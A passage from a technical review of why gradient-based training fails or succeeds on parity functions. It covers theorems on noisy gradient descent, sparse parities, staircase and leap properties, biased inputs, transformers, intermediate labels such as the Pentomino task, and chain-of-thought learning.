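At 30 bits, (T + 2)e^(−30/18) exceeds 1 from the fourth step onwards, so the theorem guarantees nothing beyond the third. If the target is the full parity, the width is n = 10d, as in the 2017 experiment, and σ is 1/√d, a common scale for starting weights, the theorem covers even one step only when the input has at least about 1,050 bits. Covering 10,000 steps takes about 1,470 bits. With a much smaller σ of 0.001, the theorem covers 1,000 steps for inputs of about 750 bits or more.

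The constants in the theorem's bound are probably very loose. For the full parity, the arcsine formula gives the exact average of c(w)² as 0.0219 at 3 bits, 0.0036 at 5 and 0.0007 at 7. The average falls by more than half per bit, while the theorem's bound shrinks by only 22% per bit. If the average continues to at least halve with each bit, the typical size of c at 31 bits is below 0.00001, compared with a bound of 0.05. The same mechanism could therefore explain failures at around 30 bits, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

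The setting also differs from ordinary training, because each step adds noise as large as the starting weights and the correlation loss is rarely used in practice. For the squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir prove a similar theorem only for a single ReLU unit. When k is even and at least 4, some choice of weights lowers that unit's loss from 1 to at most 1 − 1/(8k²), but under noisy gradient descent the loss stays exponentially close to 1. They conjecture that SGD also fails on fixed parities for a very broad class of networks. Any such theorem would have to exclude contrived networks like Abbe and Sandon's.

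### Starting weights of plus or minus one

This failure depends on the Gaussian starting weights. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) prove that gradient descent can learn the full parity if each hidden weight instead starts at +1 or −1, chosen at random.

Let m be the number of positions where x and w have opposite signs. Each of these contributes −1 to the sum w·x and every other position contributes +1, so w·x = d − 2m. The product of all the xⱼwⱼ is (−1)^m. Therefore

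x₁x₂…x_d = (w₁w₂…w_d) · (−1)^((d − w·x)/2).

The first factor on the right is a fixed sign for each hidden unit, so w·x alone determines the parity of the whole input. For instance, if w = (+1, −1, +1, −1) and x = (+1, +1, −1, −1), then w·x = 0 and m = 2. The product of the weights is +1 and m is even, so the parity of x is +1. With Gaussian weights, w·x has no such simple relation to the parity.

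A ReLU unit's output has a useful correlation with (−1)^m, although the unit does not compute it. In the simplest version of the proof, only the output weights are trained, starting from zero and using the correlation loss. The first full gradient step makes each output weight proportional to its unit's correlation with the parity. By the identity above, this correlation is the unit's sign, w₁w₂…w_d, times a number Δ that is the same for every unit. The size of Δ falls only like 1/√d and is about 0.057 at 50 bits.

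After that step, each unit's contribution to the output on a given input averages, over the random signs, to the step size times Δ² times the correct parity. Any one contribution can be wrong, but with enough units the sum has the right sign on all 2^d inputs at once, except with exponentially small probability. The required width is of order d(R/Δ)², where R is the largest output of a unit. This is order d⁴ for ReLU, where R is about d, and order d² if the activation is capped at 5. For 50 bits, these are 6.25 million and 2,500 units, ignoring constant factors. Abbe and colleagues suspect from their experiments that ReLU networks need fewer than d⁴ units.

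They also prove a version for SGD with the hinge loss, training both layers on one example at a time. The result still holds if Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to C/d perturbs the initial hidden weights. The proof uses a C of at most 1/72, so with d = 50 bits the standard deviation can be only about 0.0003.

For the negative result, Abbe and colleagues define the gradient alignment of a target f:

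GAL = average over starting weights θ of ‖Γ_f(θ) − Γ_r(θ)‖²

Here Γ_f is the population gradient with the true labels and Γ_r the one with coin tosses as labels. The gradient variance over targets holds the weights fixed and varies the target, whereas gradient alignment holds the target fixed and varies the weights. If it stays below ε when Gaussian noise moves the starting weights, then noisy gradient descent with the correlation loss has an accuracy of at most

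½ + T√ε/(2τ)

after T steps, where τ is the standard deviation of the noise in each gradient.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian starting weights, the alignment with any parity of at least half the bits is exponentially small in d. Training therefore stays at chance unless the number of steps or units is exponential. This result, unlike Shoshani and Shamir's theorem, allows noise far smaller than the starting weights, as long as it is not exponentially small. Training also fails on the full parity when the weights start at ±1 plus a Gaussian perturbation with a standard deviation above some constant. Neither proof covers standard deviations between C/d and that constant.

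Experiments partly fill the gap. Abbe and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on the full parity of 50 bits, using SGD with the hinge loss and batches of 64. Accuracy fell as they added larger perturbations to the initial ±1 weights. At standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, there was some learning on 50 bits but none on larger inputs, of up to 200 bits. Training also failed when the researchers set a fraction of the ±1 weights to zero, or drew the weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2.

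Discrete weights are therefore not enough, and the identity suggests why. A bit with weight zero has no effect on w·x. If some weights have size 1 and others size 2, the sum no longer determines the parity. Flipping one bit of weight 2 changes the parity and flipping two bits of weight 1 does not, yet both can change the sum by 4. For parities of 3 or 5 bits out of 50, the choice of starting weights made no significant difference, because the difficulty there is finding the relevant bits.

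### Why a fixed parity can still be easy

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remarked in 2017 that a parity is not difficult if the subset is known and fixed in advance. For example, an appropriate LSTM can learn the full parity. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads its input one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. It only needs to keep track of whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and switch whenever the next bit is a 1.

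The remark is correct if the designer may choose the network and its starting weights to suit the target. Random signs are one such choice, because they suit a target in which every bit counts equally. The remark does not extend to a standard ReLU network with Gaussian starting weights. Random signs also don't help when the target depends on an unknown subset of 15 bits out of 30, because w·x then mixes the relevant bits with the irrelevant ones. The designer would then have to use the information in individual examples, as Abbe and Sandon's network does.

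## What structure makes a parity-like function learnable?

The failures at around 30 bits involve parities of many bits. Gradient descent can learn a sparse parity, which depends on only a small, fixed number k of the d input bits, even when the network isn't told which bits matter. With 50 bits there are 1,225 possible pairs, 19,600 triples and about 10 billion sets of ten, so the difficulty rises steeply with k. A parity of more bits can also become easy to learn if the target contains simpler terms, or if the inputs are not uniformly random.

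### The cost of a sparse parity

For fixed k, the number of examples needed grows roughly like d^(k−1) because of the gradient of a single hidden unit. With bits of ±1 and the correlation loss, the gradient for the i-th weight of a ReLU unit is again proportional to the average of −y xᵢ over the inputs that switch the unit on. The label y is now the product of the k relevant bits.

If bit i is relevant, xᵢ occurs twice in y xᵢ and cancels, which leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, y xᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits. When the unit's weights are all equal, its on/off state correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so the weights on relevant bits receive a larger gradient. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues call this difference in correlation a Fourier gap.

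With 51 bits and equal weights, the sizes can be worked out exactly. (They are for even k, because without a bias this unit has no such signal when k is odd and greater than 1.)

| k | Gradient, relevant bit | Gradient, irrelevant bit | Batch at which random fluctuation equals the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 160 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 380,000 |
| 10 | 0.0000013 | 0.0000003 | 290 billion |

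In general, the signal shrinks like d^(−(k−1)/2) and the fluctuation like 1/√B for a batch of B examples, so B must be around d^(k−1). With d = 50, that is 50 for k = 2, 2,500 for k = 3 and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for k = 10, which is more than the number of different 50-bit inputs. The formula leaves out factors that depend on k, so it is only a rough guide for large k.

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* that a form of gradient descent needs only about d^(k−1) examples to learn a k-sparse parity, ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier guarantees for networks of similar width needed about d^(k+1). Statistical query algorithms need on the order of d^k queries, and each example gives each hidden unit a gradient with d components, so d^(k−1) examples are about the minimum for this kind of learner.

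Their network has about 2^k hidden units with the activation z^k. For k = 2, four units can compute the parity exactly:

(x₁ + x₂)² + (−x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² − (−x₁ + x₂)² = 8x₁x₂.

Training uses only the sign of each gradient component and ignores components below a threshold. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, but these updates keep the relevant weights at their size, so only the irrelevant ones disappear. The activation z^k builds the number of relevant bits, k, into the network, so the designer has to know k in advance.

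Width can partly replace data. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) measures a network's effective width, roughly the number of independent directions among the outputs of its hidden units. In its model of training, the initial effective width multiplied by the number of examples must reach about d^(k−1) before the gradient reveals the target. Computing the parity of a known subset requires only a width proportional to k.

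### Progress behind a flat curve

Barak, Edelman and colleagues tested 18 network configurations, including ordinary networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 units, single neurons with oscillating activations, and a small Transformer. The inputs had 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. They also varied the loss, the distribution of the initial weights, and the batch size, from 1 to 1,024. Fifteen of the configurations succeeded under every combination of these settings, meaning that with at least one of four learning rates, they solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. The Transformer and two networks only just wide enough to compute the parity were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16.

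In most configurations, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject random search as the explanation, even though training that wandered until it happened to find the right subset would look similar. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, yet none of a million runs did. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights and little on which examples SGD drew afterwards. Making the network wider also stopped helping after a point, whereas random search would keep getting faster with more units searching in parallel.

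The weights change even while accuracy is flat. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training and found that it grew steadily long before accuracy improved.

A simplified network explains the sudden rise. Split the input into k blocks with one relevant bit in each, and let the network output the product of k weighted sums, one per block. With the correlation loss, the population gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If all weights start at 1, the relevant ones stay equal to one another, and their common value w follows

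dw/dt = w^(k−1).

For k = 3 the solution is w = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. If each block has 10,000 bits, the irrelevant bits add random noise of about ±100 to each sum. This noise hides the growth of the relevant weight, so accuracy does not reach 51% until about 97% of the time has passed.

The experiments were small, and Barak and colleagues found that training time on larger inputs grew faster than expected from the trend on small inputs. Their proof for ordinary ReLU networks also requires specially chosen ±1 starting weights and large batches, but the experiments succeeded without either.

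### Staircases

Any function of ±1 bits can be written in exactly one way as a sum of parities with numerical coefficients. This is its Fourier expansion, and the terms in it affect how quickly a network can learn the function. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three unknown bits:

g(x) = x₁x₂x₃  
f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Linear methods, which train only an output layer on fixed features, need on the order of d³ examples to learn either function. A network with one hidden layer can learn f, but not g, from a number of examples proportional to d.

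Unlike with a single parity, a network can reduce its error on f by learning only part of the function. The terms of f are uncorrelated, so a network that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of 3. Learning x₁ reduces the error to 2, adding x₁x₂ reduces it to 1, and adding the last term reduces it to 0. For g, no function of only one or two bits reduces the error.

One can follow this through the weights of a hidden unit with a smooth activation σ. Suppose that its weights start at zero and the network's output is still close to zero. The i-th weight then grows at a rate proportional to E[f(x) σ′(w·x) xᵢ]. Near zero, the slope of the activation is

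σ′(z) = c₀ + c₁z + ½c₂z² + …

where the c's are constants. Learning then goes as follows:

- The term x₁ correlates with the first bit, so w₁ grows at rate c₀. The gradients for w₂ and w₃ are still zero.
- Once w₁ is nonzero, c₁z contains c₁w₁x₁. Together with the term x₁x₂ in the target, this makes w₂ grow at rate c₁w₁.
- Once w₁ and w₂ are both nonzero, ½c₂z² contains c₂w₁w₂x₁x₂. Together with x₁x₂x₃, this makes w₃ grow at rate c₂w₁w₂.

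If all the constants are 1, then shortly after the start w₁ ≈ t, w₂ ≈ t²/2 and w₃ ≈ t⁴/8. For g, there is only the last kind of contribution, so w₁ grows at rate c₂w₂w₃, and the other two weights grow similarly. If the weights start at zero, none of them moves. If they start at random values of around 1/√d, the growth rates are only about 1/d, and the unit has to pick up all three bits at once.

A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the property, because the last term adds no new bits after the first four. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not have it, because its second term adds both bits 2 and 3. Abbe and colleagues prove that in very wide networks with one hidden layer, a function must have this property for SGD to learn it from a number of examples proportional to d. The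 property is also sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients. The exceptions have symmetries that training cannot break, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, which stays the same if bits 1 and 3 are swapped with bits 2 and 4.

The difference is also large in practice. In *The staircase property* (2021), Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained the same five-layer network on two targets over 30 bits. It learned the ten-term staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ almost perfectly but made no progress on x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ alone. The two targets differ in their labels as well as their structure. A staircase takes many values, so each label carries more information than a single ±1.

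### Leaps

The leap of a function extends this idea to targets that bring in several new bits at once. Put the terms in the best possible order and count how many new bits each one brings in. The largest of these counts is the leap. It is 1 for a merged staircase, 2 for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ and 3 for x₁x₂x₃. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that SGD on a standard network takes about

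d^max(L−1, 1)

steps to learn almost any function with leap L that depends on a fixed number of bits, if each step uses a new example. They prove a version of this for some functions of Gaussian inputs, with a modified training procedure.

By this formula, a leap of 2 takes about as long to learn as a leap of 1, apart from logarithmic factors. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ suggests why. After w₁ has grown, w₂ grows at a rate proportional to w₃, and w₃ at a rate proportional to w₂. If both start at exactly zero, they stay there, but from small random values they can grow exponentially. Growing from 1/√d to a constant size then takes only about log d time.

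Adding one intermediate term to the target can greatly reduce the number of steps SGD needs to learn a long parity. A parity of ten bits has leap 10 and takes about d⁹ steps. If the target also includes the parity of five of those bits, the leap falls to 5 and the number of steps to about d⁴, or 6.25 million for d = 50. Abbe and colleagues describe SGD on such targets as following its own curriculum, since the terms it learns early make the later ones easier to learn.

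One experiment used 100-bit inputs and a target with terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing all the bits of the one before. The error fell in four stages separated by long plateaus, as training moved from one saddle point to the next. The longest plateau came before the network learned the last term, which adds five new bits.

### Biased inputs

A different way to make parity easier is to keep the target but change the inputs. Suppose that each bit is independent and has mean μ instead of 0. The covariance between a bit and the label (how far the two vary together after subtracting their means) is then

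μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1)

for a relevant bit and zero for an irrelevant one. Under uniform inputs μ = 0, so the covariance is zero for every bit if k is at least 2.

Even a slight bias in the input bits can make a parity learnable. In *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) trained a network with 128 hidden units on a parity of 5 bits out of 128. The network failed completely on uniform inputs but learned the parity perfectly when each bit was 1 with probability 0.6. This bias corresponds to μ = 0.2 and gives each relevant bit a covariance of only 0.0015 with the label. The covariance still shrinks exponentially with k, so a fixed bias helps only with fairly short parities. They prove that, for most distributions with independent bits, their training method works for parities of up to about log d bits.

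*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) uses a mixture that gives a much stronger signal. Half of the inputs are uniform. In the other half, the k relevant bits are either all 1 or all −1, and because k is odd, the label equals each of them. Over the whole mixture, every relevant bit has a correlation of ½ with the label and every irrelevant bit has none. After one step on the population gradient, some hidden units single out the relevant bits, and further training combines these units into the parity. The paper also proves that linear methods fail on the same data unless the number of features or the size of their weights is exponential in k, so the network succeeds by learning new features. However, the relevant bits are also correlated with one another in this mixture, so they could be found without the labels.

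A curriculum can use biased inputs already in the data. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, study data in which a small fraction ρ of the inputs has mostly +1 bits and the rest are uniform. Counting the −1s in each input is enough to pick out the biased ones, without knowing the target. For example, if inputs have d = 100 bits and the biased bits have mean μ = 0.5, a biased input has about 25 bits equal to −1 and a uniform one about 50, and the cut-off is 37.5. Training on the biased inputs first and then on the whole dataset learns any parity of fixed size k in about d steps. If ρ is below about d⁻⁴ and k is at least 6, noisy SGD on the same data in random order needs at least about d² steps.

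The conditions of this lower bound are extreme. With 100 bits, only one input in 100 million would be biased, and the theorem assumes batches of at least around 10¹⁶ examples. Abbe and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that the order matters in practice, because the curriculum helped in a broader range of settings.

The order of the inputs can have a similar effect. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) considers inputs that form a random walk, each reached from the previous one by flipping bits. When only one bit flips, the label changes exactly when that bit is relevant. With a loss that uses this order, a network with one hidden layer learns any parity of fixed size in about d steps.

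### Correlations between parts and the whole

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz propose a condition that applies to more than parities. They consider targets computed by a tree of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. Their network has the same tree shape, with a small ReLU network in place of each gate, and they train it one layer at a time, starting from the inputs. The local correlation assumption requires every gate that affects the answer to satisfy

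|E[gate output × y]| > E[y] + Δ

for some fixed Δ > 0, where the labels are arranged so that E[y] is not negative. In other words, each gate's output must predict the final label noticeably better than a constant guess does.

For a parity of four bits with μ = 0.2, the average product of each single bit with the label is 0.2³ = 0.008. For the parity of any two of the bits, the average product is 0.2² = 0.04, and the label itself has a mean of 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. The assumption therefore holds, and the signal becomes stronger at each level. Under uniform inputs all three averages are zero, so training a layer to predict the label gives it no signal for computing the parities of pairs. Labels for the intermediate steps would supply that signal directly.

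When the assumption holds and the inputs are independent and not too biased, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that their method learns the target in polynomial time. The setting is restrictive because the network must already have the right tree structure. Some forms of training do not need the assumption. Barak and colleagues give an example where a deep network learns a sparse parity almost perfectly when all its layers are trained together, although training one layer at a time does no better than chance.

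### Why transformers find parity hard

Transformers have an additional difficulty with parities of many bits, because flipping any single bit flips the answer. A transformer combines information from different positions by attention, which takes a weighted average over the input, and one bit of a long input usually has little influence on that average. Hahn proved in 2020 that without layer normalisation, flipping one bit of an n-bit input changes the output at other positions by only about 1/n. Layer normalisation, which rescales a unit's inputs to a standard size, can magnify this small change enough to compute parity. But *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that the resulting solutions are fragile, in that even tiny random changes to the weights greatly alter the output on long enough inputs. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of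 4 to 30 bits and found that this fragility increased steadily with length for parity, but hardly at all for the majority function. Their theorem describes solutions for very long inputs and does not prove that training fails to find them. It also does not apply to sparse parities, which transformers learn well, or to a transformer that writes out the running parity after each bit, since each step then depends on only a few bits.

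*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with fully connected networks on parities of half the input bits. The transformers handled wrong labels better but longer parities worse. With a fixed number of training steps, giving a transformer more distinct examples sometimes lowered its final accuracy, because training ended before it had fitted even those examples. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the other networks and used different training settings, so the architecture may not explain all of the difference.

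### Where easy parts come from

How hard a target is for gradient descent depends largely on whether some easily learned part of it already correlates with the label. The result on ±1 starting weights fits this pattern, because each hidden unit correlates with the full parity before training begins. Abbe and Sandon expect typical image and sound labels to be learnable for a similar reason. Combinations of local features explain such labels well, so a network with random weights probably computes something slightly correlated with the right answer, and some small changes to its weights will strengthen that correlation. An ordinary network has no such initial correlation to strengthen when the target is a parity of many uniform bits.

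## Why can training on the final answer alone fail when each step is easy?

Gradient descent easily learns the parity of three bits when the network receives the bits directly. The same parity can become very hard to learn if the network must first read each bit from an image, even when reading the images is also easy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a task of this kind to compare end-to-end training with decomposition. End-to-end training adjusts all parts of a system together, using only the final answer. Decomposition gives the parts separate labels for the intermediate steps.

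### Slopes of lines

Each image in the experiment has 28 × 28 black or white pixels and contains one straight line of random length, position and angle. The image's slope label y is +1 if the line goes up and −1 if it goes down. An input is a tuple of k such images, and the final label is the product y₁y₂…y_k, which gives the parity of the number of falling lines.

A small convolutional network processes each image separately, using the same weights, and outputs one score per image. A second network, similar to the one in the random-parity experiment, takes the k scores and outputs the answer. In end-to-end training, the only loss is on this answer. Decomposition adds a loss that compares each score with its image's slope label.

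End-to-end training worked for k = 1 and k = 2 but still failed after 20,000 steps of SGD for k = 3 and above. With decomposition, 2,500 steps were enough for every k tested. This is surprising because end-to-end training optimises exactly the quantity measured at test time, and each half of the problem is easy on its own.

A simplified calculation helps to explain the failure. Suppose that the second network already multiplies the scores together correctly, that the scores have a typical size of 1, and that each has a small correlation c with the true slope. Let s₂, …, s_k be the scores for the other images, and g(x₁) the gradient of the first image's score. With the correlation loss, the useful part of the gradient from the first image is, apart from its sign,

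E[y₁y₂…y_k · s₂…s_k · g(x₁)] = c^(k−1) · E[y₁ g(x₁)].

The average splits this way because the images are independent. The factor E[y₁ g(x₁)] is the gradient that slope labels would supply, and end-to-end training shrinks it by a factor of c for each additional image. The first image's contribution helps only to the extent that the network classifies all the other images correctly.

If c is 0.05, the useful part shrinks to 5% of its size for k = 2, 0.25% for k = 3 and 0.0125% for k = 4. The random fluctuation between examples stays about the same, so cancelling it takes batches 400, 160,000 and 64 million times larger.

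Even with exact gradients, the network would learn slowly. The signal grows with c, and if c grows at the rate c^(k−1), it follows the same equation as the relevant weights in the simplified model of sparse parity. For c to grow from 0.05 to 0.5 then takes 2.3 units of time for k = 2, 18 for k = 3 and 198 for k = 4.

### A bound for the composed task

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised version of the experiment. It replaces each image with a vector x of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the slope with sign(u·x), where u is a hidden vector of length 1. The final label is

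h_u(x₁, …, x_k) = sign(u·x₁) · sign(u·x₂) ⋯ sign(u·x_k).

The parity theorem dealt with an unknown subset of bits. Here all k signs count, and what the network does not know is u, which determines how to read each input. For a random u and fixed weights w, the gradient variance over targets satisfies

Var(w) ≤ G² · O(√(k log d / d))^k

where G again measures how strongly the output responds to the weights, and O(·) hides a constant.

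The proof first compares two possible targets, u and v. The correlation between sign(u·x) and sign(v·x) is (2/π) arcsin(u·v), which is never larger in absolute value than u·v. Because the k inputs are independent, the correlation between the two final labels is this single-input correlation raised to the k-th power. For example, if u·v = 0.1, the correlation is about 0.064 for one input and 0.00026 for three.

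When the dimension d is high, one can choose d^k directions that are almost perpendicular, with u·v at most about √(k log d / d) for any pair. The corresponding targets are then nearly uncorrelated, so a version of Bessel's inequality that allows small correlations limits how much a gradient can depend on which target is correct. Rotating the whole set of directions at random extends the result to a uniformly random u.

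For images of 28 × 28 pixels, d is 784. The second column below gives the theorem's bound on Var(w)/G² with the hidden constant set to 1. The third column gives the square root of that bound, which is the typical shift in the gradient, as a fraction of G, when the target changes.

| k | Bound on the variance | Typical shift in the gradient | Bound using the base in the commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
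| 1 | 0.092 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.0041 | 0.064 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.0012 | 0.034 | 0.82 |

The last column is included because the paper's commentary on the theorem gives a different base, k log d / √d. The commentary describes this base as much smaller than the ½ in the parity result, but at d = 784 it is 0.24 for k = 1 and 0.71 for k = 3, and the resulting bound rises from k = 2 onwards. The proof supports the theorem as stated, so the mistake is in the commentary.

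Even the correct version of the theorem does not explain why training fails at k = 3. It allows the gradient to shift by about 6% of G at k = 3, compared with at most 1/32,768 of G for a random parity of 30 bits. The bound is also loose, since the largest possible variance for k = 1 is about 2G²/(πd), or 0.0008G², which is around a hundredth of the value in the table. That variance is smaller than the theorem allows for k = 3, yet the real task is easy for k = 1. The theorem does show that when d is large, the gradient's dependence on u shrinks rapidly as k grows.

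### Measuring signal and noise

A more direct explanation comes from measurements on the actual network. Let h be the final label and g the gradient of the network's output on one example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define

signal = ‖E[h g]‖²  
noise = E‖h g − E[h g]‖²

where the averages are over the data, with the target fixed. The signal-to-noise ratio is the first divided by the second. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the noise by B, so the signal stands out only when B is larger than about noise/signal.

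They estimated this ratio at the starting weights, for the last layer of the network that reads the images. With end-to-end training, the ratio became extremely small from k = 3 onwards, where training also failed. When the ratio is this small, sampling noise and rounding errors can hide the signal completely. The measurement covers only one layer at the start of training, but this is a reasonable place to look for the cause because the failed runs made no progress from their starting point.

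In the line task, slope labels change both the average gradient and the noise. A second experiment isolates the noise. Imagine a network that reads a favourable news item about a company and divides an investment among k = 500 stocks. Each news item x is relevant to one stock, y(x), which always goes up, while every other stock goes up or down at random. The vector z lists the outcomes, +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, and N(x) is the network's allocation. End-to-end training maximises the profit, z·N(x). Decomposition uses an additional label that identifies the relevant stock, and maximises the amount allocated to it.

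Both methods have the same average gradient, because the outcomes of the irrelevant stocks average to zero. Their noise is very different. If Gᵢ is the gradient of the i-th output, the mean squared length of the gradient on one example is

E[‖G₁‖² + … + ‖G_k‖²] for end-to-end training  
E‖G_y‖² for decomposition.

The outputs of a randomly initialised network usually have gradients of similar size, so at the start of training the first quantity is about k times the second. With 500 stocks, an end-to-end batch of 500 examples is about as informative as a single example with the relevant stock labelled. The number of steps required by a standard guarantee for SGD is proportional to the noise. In simulations with 1,000-dimensional inputs, end-to-end training was slower and less accurate, and for large k it did not catch up in any reasonable time.

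This example uses a deliberately unrealistic stock market to show that intermediate labels can help even when they leave the average gradient unchanged, because they replace 499 coin tosses with their known average.

### The Pentomino task

The line experiment resembles an earlier one in *Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016), which trained networks on 64 × 64 pixel images, each containing three pentominoes (shapes made of five squares). The shapes vary in size and orientation, and each sits in its own 8 × 8 block. The label is 1 if all three shapes are the same type and 0 otherwise.

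Ordinary networks and several other standard methods did no better than guessing. Gülçehre and Bengio then built a two-part network. The first part looks at each of the 64 blocks separately and has 11 outputs, one for each of ten shapes and one for an empty block. The second part combines these outputs into an answer. They trained this network either on the final label alone or in two stages, with the first part learning to name the shape in each block. The test errors were:

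| Training images | Final label only | With shape labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 48.6% | 30.7% |
| 40,000 | 36.0% | 3.1% |
| 80,000 | 12.4% | 0.01% |

A larger version of the network trained on the final label alone lowered the error on 80,000 images from 12.4% to 6.7%.

Unlike in the line experiment, gradient descent did find weights that fit the training data, since the network without shape labels reached zero training error on all three datasets. With 20,000 images, however, what it learned hardly worked on new ones. To separate this failure to generalise from difficulties with optimisation, Gülçehre and Bengio also trained on a stream of new images, which a network cannot memorise. After about a million images, the error was still 27.5%. Another network, which did not rescale the outputs of the first part to a standard size, had an error of 50.1% after 1.58 million images.

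Gülçehre and Bengio describe such networks as stuck in an "effective local minimum", meaning any point where training stalls, whether because of a true local minimum, a saddle point or a loss that is much steeper in some directions than in others. The term covers more than local minima, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that Gülçehre and Bengio attributed the failure to local minima.

*A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning* (Ramapuram and Webb, 2018) later showed that a network can learn the task without shape labels. Ramapuram and Webb used an ordinary fully connected network with five small layers and no built-in division into blocks. They changed the activation function, the starting weights and the optimiser, and added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's inputs using the statistics of the current batch. The network had an error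 of 1% on the set of 80,000 images and solved the task completely with 486,000 training images. When they reproduced the earlier paper's model, it also made some progress, but only after more than 1,000 passes through the data. The original failure therefore reflects the training methods and running times of the period more than a fundamental limit.

Ramapuram and Webb proposed a harder task, All-Pairs. In its 4-4 version, an image contains eight symbols of up to four types, and the label is "true" if the symbols can be sorted into matching pairs, that is, if each type appears an even number of times. The task therefore combines recognizing symbols with computing several parities. After 100 million training images, ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network, averaged 79% accuracy, and VGG19, an older design, stayed at chance. One person who did the task by eye got 99% right.

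A network called TypeNet reached 100% with less than a twentieth of ResNet-34's weights. It compares every location in the image with a set of learned types and adds up the results over the whole image, so its later layers receive something like a count of each type. Ramapuram and Webb designed it after noticing that a network easily solves the task when given the counts directly. They built their knowledge of this useful intermediate step into the architecture rather than the labels, where Gülçehre and Bengio had put it. No model they tried, including TypeNet, fully solved the 7-7 version, which has 14 symbols of up to seven types.

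### When training everything together is better

Splitting up the training does not always help. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* gives an example of a parity that a network learns only when all its layers train together. The network's activation is z², so a single hidden layer can compute products of at most two input bits. Two such layers can compute the parity of four bits: the first computes the parity of each of two pairs, and the second combines the results.

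Suppose that we train the first layer alone, by attaching an output to it and using the four-bit parity y as the label. The gradient for the i-th weight of a unit is then proportional to

E[y · xᵢ · (w·x)].

The expression xᵢ(w·x) contains products of at most two bits, and these are uncorrelated with the parity of four bits. The gradient is therefore exactly zero for any weights, so larger batches or more precise arithmetic would not help.

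When both layers train together, the gradient has an extra factor that describes how the second layer uses the unit's output. This factor contains products of two more bits, so the gradient contains products of four bits, which can correlate with y. In experiments with three-layer networks (two hidden layers and an output) on inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, all ten runs learned parities of up to four bits within 20,000 steps. Four-layer networks learned parities of up to six bits within 50,000 steps. As expected, training failed when the parity had more bits than the network could multiply together.

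Training one layer at a time differs from decomposition as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define it, because every layer still receives only the final label. If the first layer instead received the parities of the two pairs as labels, its gradient would no longer be zero. The example therefore shows that dividing up a network does not help without information about the intermediate steps. It also shows that later layers can sometimes supply this information, at least for parities this small.

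### Writing out the steps

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and each step can use the earlier ones.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) analyses a one-layer transformer that learns the parity of k unknown bits out of d. The calculation is a tree of k − 1 steps. The first steps compute the parities of pairs of input bits, later steps combine these results in pairs, and the last step gives the answer. The bits are ±1, so each step multiplies two earlier values, a and b. The transformer does this by averaging them and applying a fixed function φ to the average, with φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1 and φ(0) = −1. Training only has to find which two earlier values to use at each step.

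Parities remain hard to learn without labels for the steps. Kim and Suzuki extend the earlier negative results from the population gradient to gradients on a finite sample, assuming these gradients contain tiny errors, which may be the ones that hinder learning most. But when every step is labeled, a single gradient update is enough to learn any parity. This result assumes teacher forcing, meaning that during training each step receives the correct values of the earlier steps instead of the model's own.

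One update is enough because the initial gradient already distinguishes the correct pair of values for each step. The transformer starts by averaging all earlier values equally, and near zero φ behaves like −1 plus a multiple of the square of this average. The square contains the product of every pair of values, but only the correct pair's product correlates with the step's label. The update therefore increases the two corresponding attention weights relative to the others.

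Labels for the intermediate steps make the search much smaller. For a parity of 32 bits out of 64, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets. The tree has 31 steps, each with at most 4,371 possible pairs, so there are fewer than 140,000 possibilities to check in total. Most of this saving comes from the extra information in the labels, which someone who already knows the hidden subset must provide. The model is also tailored to the problem, since φ is fixed in advance and attention depends only on position.

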